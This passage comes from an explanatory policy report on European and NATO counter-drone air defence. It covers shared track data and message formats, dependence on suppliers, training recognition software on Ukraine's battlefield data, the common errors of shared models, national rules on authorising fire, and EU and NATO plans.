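| Confidence | 70% for "attack drone" | How certain the sender's software was |
| Time | Identified 40 seconds ago, last detected 2 seconds ago | Whether the identification or the position is out of date |
| Confirmed by | Fighter pilot, by eye | Whether somebody has met the visual requirement |

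If nobody had visually confirmed a track, B's software could label it "reported hostile by A" and point a camera at it. If a pilot from A had already seen the drone, B's crew could skip its own visual check, so the extra fields could save time as well as prevent mistakes.

The source field also helps prevent crews from counting the same report twice. If countries A and B both send a third country a report that comes from A's radar, that country's crew may believe that two countries have confirmed the target independently. Something similar may have happened before a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

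SAPIENT messages can already carry most of this information. In the 2023 version that Marshall and colleagues describe, every message includes a time and the sender's identity. A detection report can also link to images and list the detections that the software merged to produce it. Including a confidence figure is optional, and according to the specification, the encoding drops zero values, so a receiver may be unable to tell zero confidence from a missing figure.

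The report has no dedicated field for the person who confirmed an identity. A builder could record that person in a general list of names and values, but only allies who had agreed on the names could use the entry. The British Standards Institution's later edition may differ on these points.

Confidence is the hardest field to interpret, because a 70% score may be right seven times out of ten from one maker's system but only half the time from another's.

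### A shared live air picture

Earlier warning is the strongest argument for a shared air picture. If a neighbour's radars follow a drone for 40 km before it reaches the border, the defender gains 13 minutes against a drone flying at 185 km/h and 6 minutes against one at 400 km/h. When a drone flew into Romania in late May 2026, the defence ministry had four minutes to act before it hit, according to *EU says drones are a threat but scrambles for common response* (Bertuzzi and Skujins, 2026).

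*NATO’s digital arsenal*, an analysis by the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that allies should share raw radar echoes as well as finished tracks. Link 16 carries only tracks, so each radar discards echoes it can't confidently identify. Combining these echoes could reveal a drone that no single radar could confirm.

Suppose three radars each have a 50% chance of receiving an echo from a small drone in one scan, and a 10% chance of a false echo from the same patch of sky. An echo on one radar is 5 times as likely if a drone is there as if there isn't one. Echoes on all three are 125 times as likely, provided the false echoes are independent. Combining the radars' data would help less if the same flock of birds caused false echoes on all three.

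Secrecy is the main objection, because tracks reveal information about the sensors that produced them. A radar's tracks tend to begin where it first detects approaching objects, so anyone who collected enough of them could map its approximate coverage and plan a route around it. Raw echoes would reveal even more, so the gain that ECFR describes comes with a greater loss of secrecy.

An enemy may find it easier to steal shared data from an ally than from the country that collected it. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, raised this concern about releasing American military information faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together a secret from items that are harmless on their own. But he thought much information is less sensitive than its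 classification suggests, and that over-classification can keep it from coalition partners who need it.

An intruder could also alter the shared picture, adding false tracks to make a defender waste interceptors or relabelling a friendly aircraft to cause a mistaken shoot-down. NATO has 32 members. If each had a 1% chance per year of a break-in serious enough to corrupt the picture, and the break-ins were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 28%. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of participants whatever the figure.

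Defenders can reduce these risks without giving up the shared picture. They can withhold which radar produced a track, share only tracks near a border, verify who sent each message, and compare incoming tracks with their own sensors. Each country also needs a local picture that keeps working after it disconnects from the network. An exercise could test this by having one participant secretly send false tracks for an hour.

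EU governments disagree about how far to go in sharing information. According to a leaked Council document of 30 May 2026, described by Bertuzzi and Skujins, some wanted to improve the exchange of information between authorities. Others insisted that the exchange stay voluntary and that governments classify sensitive information. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* proposes a compromise in which allies process data together in a cloud but each keeps ownership of its own. It says NATO has enough sensors and attributes the alliance's problem to speed, integration and trust.

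Recent incidents make a clearer case for sharing warnings than for sharing all data. In May 2026 a drone hit a block of flats in Galați, Romania, apparently in the same incursion that left the defence ministry four minutes to respond. The military had tracked it and sent two F-16s, but the jets could not fire for operational reasons and because of "certain legal limitations", according to ECFR's *Buzzkill*. More warning might have let them fire over open country, but more radar data would not have removed the legal limits. A shared air picture might also have prevented the Kuwait losses, but no published evidence shows which tracks the Kuwaiti forces had.

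### Dependence on a supplier

One government or company can control the software that uses a message format, even when the format itself is free for everyone. At their summit in Ankara in July 2026, NATO's members pledged to make new capabilities such as drones and AI models interoperable. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* supports that aim but warns against achieving it with American software that Europeans cannot inspect or change.

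Its main example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones from different makers. The software is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution, and European manufacturers told ECFR that they cannot see substantial parts of the code. American arms-export rules also cover some elements, which could restrict what European makers sell and to whom.

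ECFR cites the Storm Shadow cruise missile as a precedent. Britain and France gave it to Ukraine, but at first Ukraine could not use it against targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data required American approval.

The precedent is less worrying for air defence, since a supplier has little reason to stop an ally from shooting down drones over its own cities. Late updates are a more likely problem. Recognition software that goes six months without new images may miss drones introduced during that time. Support can also be interrupted. ECFR notes that Washington temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine in March 2025.

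The strongest argument against a second architecture is that America is far ahead and building another would be expensive. ECFR accepts both points. It would prefer an independent multinational body to certify and distribute shared code that all participating governments can read, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of the Linux operating system. If Washington refused, ECFR would want the EU, Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine to build their own.

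ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite* suggests a less costly approach, in which Europe could import ordinary drone parts that several trusted suppliers sell but should control mission software, data links and updates. The European Commission likewise wants member states to develop "sovereign" European command and control. For Latvia, though, software from a French company is also foreign. The right to read and modify the code would protect Latvia better than the maker's nationality. A buyer could test its independence by cutting off the supplier for a month and checking whether its own staff could add a new drone type.

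### Training on Ukraine's battlefield data

Recognition software learns from labelled images, and Ukraine has more recent images of attack drones in combat than its allies. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Share Battlefield Data to Allies, Fueling AI-Driven and Defense Systems* cites a Financial Times report of 21 January 2026 that allies would be able to train AI models on Ukraine's combat data. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov called the data a "card" in Ukraine's negotiations with other countries, according to The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*. A text on the personal site benborges.xyz (2026) says the ministry planned a "data room" with the American company Palantir, where allies could train AI to intercept drones.

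Fedorov announced on 12 March that Ukraine was opening access, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* sets out the main terms:

- The Cabinet of Ministers adopted a resolution that covers Ukrainian companies as well as international partners.
- Developers train their models on a platform at a ministry research centre, without direct access to sensitive databases.
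- The platform offers labelled photographs and video, and the ministry keeps updating them.
- The collection includes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

Ukraine already uses the data to train software in Delta that identifies targets on the ground and in the air. The announcement does not give the share of frames that show aircraft, the figure that matters most for counter-drone defence. It also omits the price, which countries qualify, and who owns a model trained on the data.

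The platform protects Ukraine's files better than handing out copies would, but a trained model can still reveal something about the images used to train it. A developer without direct access to the files may also find it harder to spot wrong labels.

Ukraine's drone deals with individual countries are broader. The sixth, which Latvia signed in June 2026, covers the exchange of technology and experience, including in setting up an integrated air-defence system, according to ERR News' *Estonia, Ukraine stop short of signing drone deal after Zelenskyy visit*. Estonia signed only a declaration of intent that week.

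Ukraine's data should help most with recognising drones that allies have seldom filmed. The data will likely help less with telling those drones from civil aircraft, which no longer fly over Ukraine. Software trained on thousands of Shaheds and hardly any light aircraft could make the dangerous mistake of identifying a light aircraft as a drone, so allies would need to add images of their own civil air traffic. Comparing the same software trained with and without the Ukrainian images would show how much they help, but the ministry's announcement reports no such comparison.

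### When every ally runs the same model

Pooling data is safer than having every ally use one trained model, because identical models make identical mistakes. Suppose a drone crosses three countries, and each country's software misses 10% of drones of this type. If the errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. A shared model trained on pooled data might miss just 3%, but a drone it misses in the first country may also get through the other two.

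| | Missed by one country | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models with independent errors | 10% | 0.1% |
| One shared model | 3% | 3% |

The shared model is better for the first country on the route, while separate models are better for the last. Real programs would fall somewhere between these cases, because they are trained on similar images and the same fog makes them less accurate.

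A common model also makes an attacker's work easier. An enemy who recovered one interceptor could test different paint and shapes on its own drones until the interceptor's software stopped recognising them, then use the same disguise against every ally. False alarms are just as serious. If the model mistakes a friendly aircraft for an attack drone, three countries using it may all report the aircraft as hostile, and a crew could treat the three reports as strong confirmation.

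Allies can keep much of the benefit by sharing data but training different models on it. This costs more, and small countries may not have enough engineers. Those countries could buy from at least two suppliers and use the second supplier's program only to check tracks that may be crewed aircraft.

### Common rules on what a person must decide

An article in The Strategist argues for a binding European framework that sets clear jurisdiction and the same thresholds for stopping a drone in every country. It cites fifteen drones that flew from a Belgian military site into Germany in 2025 while police tracked them across the border. Where national rules differ, a drone could become a lawful target, or stop being one, when it crosses a border.

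The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) gives this argument some support. It describes national rules as highly fragmented and notes that some member states have none. Many operators of power stations and other important sites can detect a threatening drone but have no legal authority to stop it.

Governments reply that the use of force is a national decision. The leaked Council document calls counter-drone security "primarily a national competence", and the Commission accepts that member states are responsible for responding to incidents. Member states also have practical reasons to set different rules. A rule strict enough to protect airliners approaching Brussels airport could stop a crew in eastern Latvia from firing in time, while a rule written for eastern Latvia could put those airliners at risk.

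Allies have already acted together without a common rule. A Dutch pilot carried out a Polish commander's order in September 2025, and Romanian jets shot down a drone over Estonia in May 2026. In both cases a pilot was present to judge the target. An automatic gun or interceptor operating across a border would be harder to handle, because the two countries might disagree about whether a person must approve each shot.

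Countries could agree on a smaller set of rules. Each would tell its neighbours who can authorise fire and whether a person has to see the target, and would record who permitted each engagement or period of automatic fire. Thresholds would still differ, but neighbouring crews would know what they are. The incidents so far are much stronger evidence for clear authority than for identical rules.

### What the EU and NATO have planned

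European leaders took up the idea of a continental network in the autumn of 2025. At a summit in Copenhagen, Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called for a "European network of anti-drone measures", according to DW. The main plans made since then focus on buying, testing and connecting equipment.

| Date | Plan | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | EU defence readiness roadmap | European Drone Defence Initiative, due by the end of 2027; Eastern Flank Watch, due by the end of 2028 |
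| 11 February 2026 | European Commission action plan | Common data formats, a yearly exercise, joint testing and voluntary joint purchasing |
| July 2026 | NATO summit in Ankara | More than $40 billion for counter-drone defence over five years; a pledge of interoperability |
| 28 September 2026 | Five joint EU defence projects | EU funding for work that includes drones, air defence and the eastern border |
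| 5 November 2026 | NATO counter-drone marketplace | 16 products from five companies, with contracts valid for 18 months |

The Commission's plan goes furthest on shared information. It attributes the lack of a common picture of low-altitude airspace to differences in data formats, classification rules and reporting chains. It proposes exploring a platform on which national authorities would see drone incidents in near real time. A study will also examine options for a common legal framework by 2030, which could include common terms and minimum performance requirements. The plan does not propose a rule on when a machine may fire. DW notes that many of the plan's measures depend on voluntary participation.

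Anews' *NATO launches counter-drone marketplace to speed up access to defense technologies* (2026) reports that members can order from the NATO marketplace's catalogue without a new tender. The money comes from a commitment that The Brussels Times' *NATO unveils $40b anti-drone plan as operator training accelerates* reported in July. Contracts last 18 months, and NATO will hold regular competitions for new products, which partly addresses the complaint that procurement lags behind drones.

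The EU has also begun to organise joint work with Ukraine. A Drone Alliance with 18 founding members first met on 11 September 2026. It adopted its terms of reference at a second meeting in November, but its working groups had not yet started work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-Ukraine drone alliance ramps up efforts to counter evolving battlefield threats*.

Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026) says a confidential EU report found that only a third of counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030, although investment grew sixfold in 2025. Fakti.bg attributes the report to the European Defence Agency and lists limited compatibility and fragmented procurement among the causes of the delays. ECFR's *Buzzkill* calls the mixture of NATO, EU and national projects a "hotch-potch" that could delay a common picture. It describes the national projects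 on the eastern flank as the most promising and recommends that the EU help pay for them.

### Three ways to share less

Countries can exchange tracks and requests for help while each keeps control of its own weapons. NATO is working towards this kind of limited interface, with a common architecture that does not require common equipment, according to IBTimes UK. But SAPIENT includes commands that arm and start an effector, so a country that wants sole control of its weapons has to block those commands where its network connects to an ally's.

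National control also takes time. Suppose an operator in A spends 20 seconds identifying each jet-powered drone, and an operator in B then spends 20 seconds approving each shot. In 45 seconds, B can approve one shot, while a single operator who handles both steps in 20 seconds can approve two. Advance permission, like the permission Poland's commander gave his pilots in September 2026, would recover some of the loss.

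Another compromise is to release information in tiers. Police and airports might receive a drone's approximate position. Allied crews who may have to fire would get precise tracks with the extra identification fields, and only a few close partners would see raw echoes. The source field could name the type of evidence, such as "radar and camera", without identifying the radar, though crews would then need an anonymous sensor number to recognise repeated reports. Governments must settle these tiers before an attack, since no official can review each track in the 45 seconds available. The Pentagon is about to try AI for classifying information, which could speed up the preparation but also spread a wrong classification faster.

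Allies could also share tests without sharing models. Each country would run its own software on the same hidden collection of tracks and images, and an independent centre would publish the error rates. Small allies would gain most, because measuring rare errors takes a large collection. If software makes no false alarms on 3,000 harmless tracks, its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Ten countries could assemble that collection by contributing 300 tracks each, and their different civil traffic would make it a better test than 3,000 tracks from one place.

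The Commission plans a shared testing method and an EU counter-drone centre of excellence by early 2027. A shared test can miss the same weakness in every product, so the centre would have to add new drones continually and keep the test pictures secret from manufacturers. NATO has set aside €3.1 million for members and commands to do further tests on the products in its marketplace. That is about 0.009% of the $40 billion its members intend to spend, although many of them also pay for their own tests.
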